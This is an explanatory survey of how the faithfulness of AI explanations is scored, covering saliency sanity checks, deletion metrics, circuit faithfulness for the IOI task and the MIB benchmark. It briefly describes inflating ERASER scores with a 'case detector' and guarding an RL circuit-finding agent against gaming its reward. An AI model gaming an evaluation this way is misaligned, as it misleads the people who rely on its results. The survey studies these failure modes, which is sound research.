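In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. A simple model shows why it should. If the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. In one test, the researchers randomized a real network's weights all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or in one layer at a time. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network.

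According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, gave heatmaps that did not depend on the network's weights or training data, though both had performed well on other metrics. A deletion test could easily miss this fault. The outline of a dog is useful to almost any classifier that recognizes dogs, so deleting the outline is likely to lower the classifier's score whether or not the heatmap reflects this particular network.

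*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the randomization test too, showing that the test's results depend on the data. The paper uses images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one model trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed the test. Its heatmaps highlighted the object the model had to name and looked clearly different from those of a random network. In a photograph with only one object, a heatmap has little else to highlight, which may be why the original test found so little change. Failing the original test is a reason to doubt a method, but not proof that its heatmaps never depend on the model.

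### Inconsistent scores

Even if a researcher accepts deletion as a test, which method scores best can depend on the image and on details of the calculation. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using methods from psychological testing. They could not check the metrics' validity directly, because they would have needed the correct heatmaps. They instead checked reliability, the consistency of a test's results, because an unreliable metric cannot be valid.

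Psychologists often have several raters give the same person a set of tests, and then see whether the raters agree. Tomsett and colleagues treated the network as the person, the attribution methods as the tests and each image as a rater. A reliable metric should rank the methods in much the same order on every image. They proposed measuring this with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

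α equals 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. If the images disagree half as much as random rankings would, α is 0.5. The researchers also checked whether different metrics gave high scores to the same heatmaps, as metrics that measure the same thing should.

The experiment tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on a CIFAR-10 network with 86 per cent accuracy. The researchers calculated AOPC twice, deleting the most relevant pixels first and then the least relevant first. A third metric altered one pixel at a time and correlated the change in output with the pixel's heatmap score. The researchers filled the altered pixels in two ways, with the average colour and with random colours, because earlier papers had used various fills, mostly without explanation.

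The metrics' scores varied widely between images and were sensitive to implementation details. The metrics also did not measure a single notion of faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that rankings of attribution methods based on these metrics can be untrustworthy, but they studied only one network and one dataset, so the results do not show how large the problem is elsewhere. Inconsistency between images is especially serious when a single explanation matters, as when a bank must explain why it refused a loan. ROAR cannot help there because it scores a method as a whole, not individual heatmaps.

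### Inflated scores

Hsia and colleagues showed how to raise scores on ERASER without improving the explanations. They exploited the weakness that Hooker and colleagues had tried to remove. A film review with its most important words cut out does not read like a normal review, so a second model can learn to tell the two apart.

They trained such a model, a "case detector", to recognize whether a text was complete, consisted only of an explanation, or had the explanation removed, and to identify the label the explanation was for. They then combined it with the original classifier. When the text was complete, the original classifier answered as usual, so its predictions and explanations stayed the same. The combined system gave the predicted label a probability of 1 when the text consisted only of an explanation and 0 when the explanation was missing.

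The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews, where a higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation.

| Explanation method | Original score | Score with the case detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector, randomly chosen words scored higher than any of the real methods had without it. The average gain was 0.59 on film reviews and 0.63 on a set of yes-or-no questions. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on film reviews, because the classifier was already confident when given the explanation alone, which left little room for improvement.

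Nobody could produce these gains by accident, and Hsia and colleagues do not accuse anyone of using the trick. Their result matters more when researchers train models to do well on the metrics, as in the 2023 paper on insertion and deletion. Such a model could score well because it has learned to respond differently to incomplete inputs, even if the explanations are no better.

An attempt to fix these metrics had a similar problem. EVAL-X, a set of metrics from Jethani and colleagues, tests whether a separate model can predict the label from the explanation alone. This model is trained on texts with random words hidden, so incomplete texts resemble its training data. EVAL-X was meant partly to catch explanations that merely encode the label, for instance by highlighting a full stop for a positive review and a comma for a negative one. But Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways of encoding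 the label that got optimal scores.

### Why the metrics disagree

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness would still sometimes disagree even if every input were familiar and nobody tried to cheat. For example, a model might give a film review a score of 0.9 for being positive if it contains "superb" or "delightful", and 0.5 if it contains neither. Suppose a review contains both words, and an explanation names only "superb". Keeping only that word leaves the score at 0.9, so sufficiency is 0, which is perfect. Deleting only that word also leaves the score at 0.9, because "delightful" is still there, so comprehensiveness is 0 too, which is the worst result this model allows.

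If the model instead needs both words to give 0.9, keeping only "superb" lowers the score to 0.5, and so does deleting it. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are then both 0.4, which is the worst possible result on sufficiency and the best possible on comprehensiveness for the same explanation. The results changed because "superb" was enough for the first model without being necessary, whereas the second model needs it together with the other word.

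An explanation that named both words would do well on both metrics, for either model. But Shanklin and colleagues prove that when explanations have a fixed length, the metrics don't always agree on which is best. Their example is a model with four input features that outputs a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature lowers that score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Three explanations each assign importance scores to the four features, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the top two.

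The third metric, infidelity, evaluates the importance scores themselves. In this example, it is the average squared difference between each feature's importance score and the fall in the model's output when that feature is removed.

| Importance scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
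| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. The first exactly matches the fall in score from removing each feature individually, so its infidelity is zero. But it ranks last on sufficiency, because features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, while features 2 and 3 give 7. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model is not especially strange.

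The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often. Shanklin and colleagues argue that metrics disagree because they apply a shared idea of accuracy to different claims, not because researchers have rival ideas of accuracy or because the metrics measure the same thing with different amounts of error. They rewrote eight published metrics in a common form and found that all eight assessed an explanation using the model's scores on the original input and on altered versions of it. The metrics differed in which alterations they used, which result counted in the explanation's favour and how they combined the results. A list of words does not make a definite claim, such as "these words were enough" or "these words were necessary", so whoever chooses the metric has to supply one.

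If this is right, better measurement will not eliminate the disagreement. But this probably does not explain all of the disagreement. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores depended on implementation details, and few people would say that filling a pixel with grey instead of noise changes what the explanation claims. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether such choices are part of a metric's meaning or a source of error. Their argument also covers only metrics that keep the model fixed, which excludes ROAR.

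### What researchers did next

Two large comparisons show how often the disagreement appears in practice. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared six attribution methods on nine image models and five language models, using five metrics. One was AOPC, and another, the area between the curves, subtracts from it the AOPC obtained by deleting the *least* relevant pixels first. Deleting any pixels does some damage, and the subtraction removes much of the damage unrelated to the heatmap. For a third metric, which used planted ground truth, Li and colleagues painted patches onto some images, reversed their labels and trained models on the result, so that a correct heatmap had to highlight the patches.

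These are some of their results for ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Higher is better in every column. GradCAM draws coarse heatmaps from one of the network's later layers.

| Heatmap | AOPC | Area between the curves | Planted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 0.599 | 0.008 | 0.078 |
| GradCAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.998 |

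A random heatmap had almost the same AOPC as GradCAM, which fits the finding by Hooker and colleagues that random deletion alone ruins a classifier's output. The random heatmap scored close to zero on the area between the curves. GradCAM was the worst of the three real methods on AOPC and the best on the area between the curves, although one metric is part of the formula for the other. The correlation between these two metrics was only 0.29 across all the image and text models. The planted patches clearly separated the real methods from the random heatmap but hardly separated the real methods from one another.

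Some of the metrics agreed. The highest correlation between any two was 0.58. The lowest, −0.59, also indicated agreement because it involved infidelity, for which lower scores are better. Li and colleagues did not expect any one type of metric to measure faithfulness accurately, and they ranked the methods by an average of all five.

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ran a larger comparison called LATEC, which covered 17 attribution methods, 20 metrics and 7,560 combinations of method, metric, model and dataset. Eleven of the metrics were for faithfulness, and the researchers tested whether each method's ranks on those eleven varied less than random ranks would. On images, they did in 44 per cent of cases on average. This was true in every case for Expected Gradients and in none for occlusion, which covers parts of the image one at a time. A test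 with so few metrics can miss moderate agreement, so agreement in the other 56 per cent of cases was not necessarily as low as chance.

LATEC is also evidence of which metrics researchers were still using. Klein and colleagues chose standard metrics that widely used software libraries already included. In 2024 these included pixel flipping, the region-based test of Samek and colleagues, RISE's deletion and insertion scores, and ROAD, but not ROAR. Klein and colleagues listed 18 earlier studies that compared attribution methods, none of which had used more than four distinct metrics. They recommended ranking the methods separately on many metrics and averaging the ranks. This protects against an unlucky choice of metric, but if Shanklin and colleagues are right that the metrics test different claims, the average rank combines results about different claims.

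Researchers did use retraining. Song and colleagues list eleven papers that used ROAR to compare attribution methods. Eight date from 2020 and 2021, and the latest is from 2025. The list is incomplete, so it cannot establish that interest declined. Researchers also kept using other checks on a modest scale. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reused two of the reliability tests from Tomsett and colleagues, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the weight-randomization test on its new image model.

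Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) give the broadest count in *Unifying VXAI*. They searched the literature up to January 2025 and found 362 publications that had proposed an automatic metric for explanations or a new version of one. The table shows how many publications they list for some of the main types.

| Type of metric | Publications |
|---|---|
| Compare with a known or human-marked answer | 119 |
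| Delete or alter inputs in order of importance | 75 |
| Explain a transparent model | 12 |
| Retrain the model | 10 |
| Randomize the model's parameters | 5 |

Researchers had therefore produced many versions of the deletion test and far fewer of the tests that change the model. These figures count proposals, not use, and some of the 75 papers appeared before the main criticisms. Nauta and colleagues also counted papers that only applied a metric, so the difference between their 31 papers and these 75 does not measure growth. The evidence shows that researchers kept using and repairing deletion metrics, but not whether the share of papers using them rose or fell.

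Tests with people did not replace deletion metrics, and the surveys described earlier found such tests to be uncommon. In some applied fields, even automatic metrics are rare. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) reports that the vast majority of genomics studies use a single explanation method and describe only isolated successes. In the paper's comparison of several methods on one task, predicting where certain proteins bind to DNA, the methods often gave contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

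## How did faithfulness come to mean reproducing a model's behaviour with a circuit?

A deletion test can show that a language model relied on the word "superb" in a film review, but not what the model did with it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings, therefore applied the same idea to the model's parts. They disable, or ablate, some of its components and check whether it can still do a task. A circuit is the subset of components and connections that they believe carries out the task.

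The usual test of a circuit closely resembles ERASER's sufficiency score, except that it keeps only the circuit rather than only the words in the explanation. Removing a component raises the same problem as deleting a pixel, because later components take its signal as input and the researcher has to put something in its place. The replacement can be zero, the component's average signal over many prompts, or its signal on one other prompt.

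### The "Mary and John" circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification, or IOI. They chose it because it is meaningful in ordinary language and a simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

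"Interpretability in the Wild" measured success by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score for the right name (such as "Mary") minus the score for the wrong one (such as "John"). Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 Small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher score 99.3 per cent of the time.

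The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced the signal from one head at a time with the signal the same head produced on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and noted which replacements made the logit difference fall. Then they looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on.

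The researchers ended with a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Two findings did not fit this account. A few heads pushed the output away from the right answer. And when the researchers disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads, which they called backups, copied the name instead.

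### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three different names. These sentences keep the grammar but have no repeated name, so the average contains no information about which name is correct. They used averages instead of zeros because zero is an arbitrary value that later components may never normally receive.

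They then applied three criteria.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the whole model. The model's logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.

**Completeness** requires the circuit to include everything the model uses for the task. The researchers gave the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of the explanation. The film review containing both "superb" and "delightful" posed the same problem for sufficiency. To find such gaps, the researchers disabled the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model and compared the results. If the circuit is complete, both should lose about the same amount of performance, whichever heads they disable. Because 26 heads have about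 67 million possible subsets, the researchers could test only a sample. Disabling random subsets or whole classes of heads revealed little difference, but a search for the worst subsets found a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference.

**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, they found a situation where removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value.

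They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that work against the answer. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the model's, so by faithfulness alone it was better than the full circuit. It was less complete when tested on random subsets, although the deliberate search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

Jacovi and Goldberg used "faithfulness" to refer to the process behind a prediction, but here it meant matching the model's performance. The other two criteria, which were harder to calculate, had to cover the rest of the earlier meaning. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) calls completeness the closest proxy for similarity between the circuit's algorithm and the model's, but also computationally intractable. It adds that agreement on one input is very weak evidence that the two algorithms are alike.

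Wang and colleagues also tested their understanding in a way that none of these scores captures. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time when they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", but only 0.4 per cent of the time when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They admitted that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

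### The circuit as an answer key

Finding a circuit by hand took a great deal of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a network of components joined by edges, and works as follows:

1. Start at the output and consider each edge that leads into it.
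2. Replace the signal on that edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt, such as a sentence with different names.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output from the full model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.
4. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, remove the edge for good.
5. Repeat for the components that remain, moving back towards the input.

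"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested its algorithm, ACDC, against circuits from earlier studies, including IOI. It treated each edge as right or wrong according to whether it was in the published circuit. On "Greater-Than", a task in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which people had already identified.

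On IOI, the researchers scored ACDC by how well it separated the edges in the published circuit from the others, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is guessing. With KL divergence as its target, ACDC scored 0.869 when it used signals from corrupted prompts but 0.539 when it used zeros. With corrupted prompts and logit difference as the target, it scored 0.589. The researchers found that a search for a large logit difference failed to recover heads that reduce it, which may be one reason for the lower score.

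The IOI circuit was a hypothesis with known gaps in 2022, and this test also made it a standard for judging other methods in 2023. Two of the people who built the test had helped to find circuits used in it. Arthur Conmy co-wrote the IOI study, and Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote a study of how a small model completes Python documentation. Conmy and colleagues warned that the published circuits probably contained unnecessary edges and lacked some important ones, which limited what their comparison could prove.

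A later result made overlap with the published circuits look less useful. According to *PAHQ* (2025), Michael Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit could share 90 per cent of its components with the one people had found and still have a faithfulness of 0 or 51 per cent. Researchers could respond by relying more on faithfulness, which can be measured without a published circuit. *PAHQ* added Hanna and colleagues' faithfulness measure to those from the ACDC paper. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an AI agent to find circuits, still uses the published circuits to check that the agent has not merely found a way to get a high faithfulness score. It treats recovering them as evidence of a real mechanism because people, not the agent's reward, produced them.

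### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The most systematic version of the faithfulness score is in Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They took it from earlier work by Samuel Marks and colleagues:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. The function m measures task performance, for which Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference between the right answer to the prompt and the right answer to an altered version of it. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than a fully ablated network, and 1 means it matches the full network.

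Suppose the full network scores m(N) = 3.5, the ablated network m(∅) = 0.5 and the circuit m(C) = 2.9. The circuit recovers 2.4 of the 3.0 points between the ablated and full networks, so f = 2.4 ÷ 3.0 = 0.8. The IOI study's version, which does not subtract the ablated network's performance, would give 2.9 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 0.83.

If only the replacement signals change, and the circuit and prompts stay the same, the full network's 3.5 doesn't change because nothing in it is ablated, but the other two numbers can. The first row below repeats the example, and the other two rows use invented values.

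| Replacement signals | m(N) | m(∅) | m(C) | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From another prompt | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Average over many prompts | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Zeros | 3.5 | −0.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

A score above 1 means that the circuit's output favours the right answer more strongly than the full network's does, which can happen if the ablation disables heads that push the output away from that answer. Scores can also be negative. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits both on the task they came from and on other tasks, and its scores include −0.47 and 1.25.

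Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured this sensitivity on real circuits. They listed six choices in any ablation: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths; which replacement signals to use; which word positions to ablate; whether to destroy or restore information; and whether to ablate inside or outside the circuit. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

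They then changed one thing at a time in the test that had given the IOI circuit its 87 per cent.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use signals from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every word position, not only where the circuit says | Lower |
| Average the replacement signals over more sentences | Higher |
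| Use sentences that mention the wrong name first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and word positions but tested it by ablating whole heads. The first row shows the test that best matches their description, in which Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit at the specified positions. The median score was well over 100 per cent, which is awkward for the original result.

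Arithmetic explains the last row. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 2 on both. The averages are 2.5 and 2, which gives a score of 80 per cent. But the circuit scores 50 per cent on the first sentence and 200 per cent on the second, which average 125 per cent. Miller and colleagues also found that scores on single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Tomsett and colleagues had found the same weakness in deletion metrics for images.

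Miller and colleagues argued that there is often no single correct ablation. Their example was a tiny model compiled from written instructions, so they knew its algorithm. One edge in this model carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's signal with one from another input therefore changes nothing, which makes the edge seem unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros removes the positions, which makes the edge seem essential. Conmy and colleagues had tested methods that used signals from other inputs, but graded them against a reference circuit based on zeros. When the reference circuit was based on the same ablation as the methods, all three methods Conmy and colleagues had tested recovered it perfectly.

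The choice of ablation helps define the task. For IOI, ablating with zeros tests whether a circuit includes the mechanism for deciding to output a name at all, while ablating with averages tests whether it picks the right name once that is settled. Shanklin and colleagues made a similar argument about explanations of inputs, that the choice of metric determines part of the claim being tested. This argument doesn't justify every difference in scores, though, because a circuit's score should not depend on how many sentences went into an average.

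*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the sensitivity leads researchers to choose worse circuits. It compared pairs of circuits of equal size by how often each gave the same answer as the intact model on new prompts. Among circuits from four automated methods on four tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, the circuit rated more faithful had fewer matching answers in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. These scores used signals from other prompts. In a separate experiment with edited versions of the published Greater-Than circuit, the rate was 4.4 per cent when the scores used signals from other prompts and 53.4 per cent, slightly worse than chance, when they used zeros.

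Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to what they call context distortion, in which the remaining components receive signals they would not get in the intact model. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of the 100 persistent errors they selected. However, they still ablated everything outside the circuit when they counted matching answers. Their results show that two reasonable tests of behaviour often disagree, but do not establish that either test identifies the true mechanism.

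A more basic question is whether the behaviour is concentrated in a small circuit at all. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) devised statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, contains most of it and has no unnecessary parts, and applied them to six published circuits. The circuits built into artificial models came close to the ideal, while those found in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

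### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers were comparing new methods with old ones on whatever tasks and metrics they chose, so Mueller and colleagues built MIB to set lasting standards. They acknowledged that proposing a benchmark means taking a position on what matters in a field.

The benchmark's main tasks are IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC, a set of school science questions. It includes IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, which presumably makes it easier to relate new results to old ones. It includes the other two because researchers had hardly studied them. The paper explains that if everyone works on the same tasks, methods may improve only on those tasks, and that new tasks can show whether the progress is real. ARC is also closer to the tests that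 developers use for current models.

The four ordinary models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Llama-3.1 8B has almost 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, which was included because it was prominent in earlier research. But GPT-2 Small can do only one of the four tasks. It got 92 per cent of the IOI sentences right, compared with 6 per cent of the colour questions, 3 per cent of the science questions and at most 10 per cent of the arithmetic. A circuit for a task that a model cannot do would explain little, so the benchmark uses GPT-2 Small only for IOI. A fifth model has a planted IOI circuit, so the researchers know which edges are correct.

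MIB bases its IOI sentences partly on the original ones, but uses 43 templates instead of 15 and adds new names, places and objects. It takes its replacement signals from a variant of the sentences with three different names.

#### Two scores instead of one

Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two goals. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task, while others wanted every component that affects the task, including harmful ones such as the IOI heads that make the correct name less likely. Mueller and colleagues considered both goals valid and defined a separate score for each.

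Both scores use circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges to all of them, so that the result does not depend on an arbitrary cut-off. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, and zero is best.

A simple average over three circuit sizes shows the difference. One method finds circuits with f = 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, giving a CPR of 0.93 and a CMD of 0.07. Another finds circuits with f = 0.8, 1.6 and 1.2. It has a better CPR, 1.2, but a worse CMD, 0.33, because two of its circuits overshoot the model's own behaviour.

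#### The results for circuits

The best method on average was EAP-IG-inputs, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each edge instead of testing the edges one by one. It builds on integrated gradients, the attribution method that had done worse than random in Hooker and colleagues' retraining tests. On IOI with GPT-2 Small, it had a CMD of 0.03, against 0.75 for a random choice of edges. Testing each edge exactly did slightly better there, at 0.02, but much worse on Qwen, at 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suggested that this was partly because the exact method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures the effect of each edge separately, and those effects may not predict what happens when many edges are ablated at once.

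Methods did better when they searched for circuits with the same kind of ablation that MIB uses for scoring, which replaces signals with those from an altered prompt. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the search then resembles the test. The model with the planted circuit can be used to check whether the advantage is real, and there the result is reversed. The table compares two versions of EAP, a simpler relative of the best method.

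| Replacement signals during the search | CMD on IOI, GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Recovery of the planted circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| From an altered prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Averages | 0.29 | 0.78 |

The difference in the last column is small and comes from one artificial model, so it does not show that averages are better. But it suggests that a large lead on CMD may come partly from the match between the search and the test.

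#### The results for concepts

MIB's second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular concept. For addition, the concept might be whether to carry a one. The researchers run the model on 17 + 25, which requires carrying a one, and replace the supposed carry signal with the signal from 30 + 47, which doesn't. If they have found the right signal, the model should output 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of these swaps that give the expected answer. This track also includes RAVEL, a dataset of questions about cities.

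Researchers can look for the signal among a layer's ordinary neurons, which are the individual numbers in its output, or use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites those numbers as a few features from a large dictionary. Mueller and colleagues used the same procedure to select the relevant neurons or features, and compared both with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions specifically for the concept. The scores are averages across the layers of Gemma-2.

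| Concept | DAS | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a colour question | 95 | 84 | 73 |
| Answer to an easy science question | 88 | 82 | 70 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 64 |
| Carrying a one | 31 | 33 | 32 |

The SAE features did no better than the neurons and sometimes clearly worse. DAS has the advantage of being trained on the concept itself, but the comparison between neurons and SAE features was even. Mueller and colleagues considered the Gemma-2 results on addition, in the last row, no better than chance. The model may not carry ones at all. A low score can therefore mean that the method failed or that the researchers guessed wrongly about how the model works.

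### The shared task and the work of 2026

MIB has a public leaderboard with a private test set. Researchers can develop a method on public data, but must upload their circuits to be scored on sentences they have not seen. For IOI, the private sentences contain names and objects that do not appear in the public data. This protects against methods that fit particular sentences, but not against methods that suit only IOI.

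BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two methods for finding concepts. Combining the scores of several existing methods worked best on CPR, while discarding edges whose estimated effect changed from positive to negative between samples of the data worked best on CMD. The organizers concluded that there was "no clear winner".

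On IOI with GPT-2 Small, the best combined method had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. If f averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43, so the two figures must come from different sets of circuits. One set greatly exaggerates the model's preference for the right name, and the other closely matches it. A single faithfulness score would have hidden this difference. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) also used the two scores to distinguish overshoot from a close match. A rival method had a higher CPR than the paper's own, mostly because of overshoot. But when the paper subtracted each CMD from 1 and added up the results for 12 combinations of model and task, its own method got 9.1 and the rival 1.0.

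The published entries also concentrated on the older task. All three circuit teams had results for IOI on GPT-2 Small and Qwen. Only one had results for the easier science questions, and only on one model. None had results for the harder ones. Arad and colleagues suggest that limits on memory, running time and access to computer chips may explain this. On GPT-2 Small, most of the better methods already had a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03 on IOI, so they had hardly any room to improve.

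The new methods improved on DAS for concepts. One raised the score for a city's continent on Llama from 75 to 84. Arad and colleagues cautioned that very flexible methods can find almost any concept, including ones the model does not contain.

BlackboxNLP's 2026 call for papers has a special track for reproducing established results with proper controls, partly in response to evidence that popular methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. The call does not announce another MIB competition, but the MIB leaderboard was to stay open and researchers still use the benchmark. *Slaying the Hydra* used it in October.

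The table shows what the main studies carried over from one another and what they changed.

| Study | Tasks | Models | Replacement signals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | IOI | GPT-2 Small | Averages | Difference in performance from the full model |
| Conmy and colleagues, 2023 | IOI and five others | GPT-2 Small and smaller models | Another prompt, or zeros | Overlap with known circuits; KL divergence |
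| Mueller and colleagues, 2025 | IOI and three others for circuits | GPT-2 Small, three larger models and one with a planted circuit | Altered prompt | CPR and CMD |
| Geng and colleagues, 2026 | IOI, three other published circuits and ten artificial tasks | Language models and small artificial ones | All three kinds | KL divergence, checked against matching answers |

IOI is the only task in every row, while the formula and the ablation kept changing. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons for choosing IOI again: its single-word answers are easy to score, GPT-2 Small gets some sentences right and some wrong, and there are earlier findings to compare with.

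Papers that use the same formula can run different tests. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses MIB's formula and accepts the smallest circuit it finds that scores at least 85 per cent. But it starts from an altered prompt and restores the circuit's signals, whereas MIB starts from the original prompt and ablates everything outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues had pointed out that restoring signals lets information leak through edges outside the circuit. *Where Animacy Lives* also averages the scores of individual examples, a method that had raised the IOI circuit's score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar leniency in most studies, which keep all the outgoing connections of the chosen components, including ones that the search never identified.

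Some researchers have responded by reporting more scores. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates a circuit in six ways and reports results for several kinds of ablation, because a single faithfulness score can reverse the ranking of methods. More scores don't address the familiarity of the task, since an AI agent that appears to discover the IOI circuit may be remembering it from published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit from the literature, down to the name movers and individual head numbers, although it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

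## How did sparse autoencoders come to be scored, and did the scores predict usefulness?

Circuit research explains a model in terms of its own parts. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, argued that neurons, the most obvious of those parts, were poor units for people to study because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In the standard example, one neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Many researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose features people can ideally interpret one at a time. Nobody has a list of the concepts inside a language model to check those features against, so SAE research also needed stand-in scores.

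### How an SAE works

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. On this hypothesis, a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across several neurons. The patterns overlap, but most concepts are absent from any one input, so the patterns rarely interfere with one another.

Suppose a layer with two neurons must represent three concepts. A cat produces the activity (1, 0), a car (−0.5, 0.87) and a boat (−0.5, −0.87). If we draw these patterns as arrows, they point in evenly spaced directions. The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so its value is hard to interpret alone. But we can tell which concept is present by comparing both neurons' values with each arrow.

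An SAE learns to make this comparison. In its basic form, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues set out in *SAEBench* (2025), it consists of two equations:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

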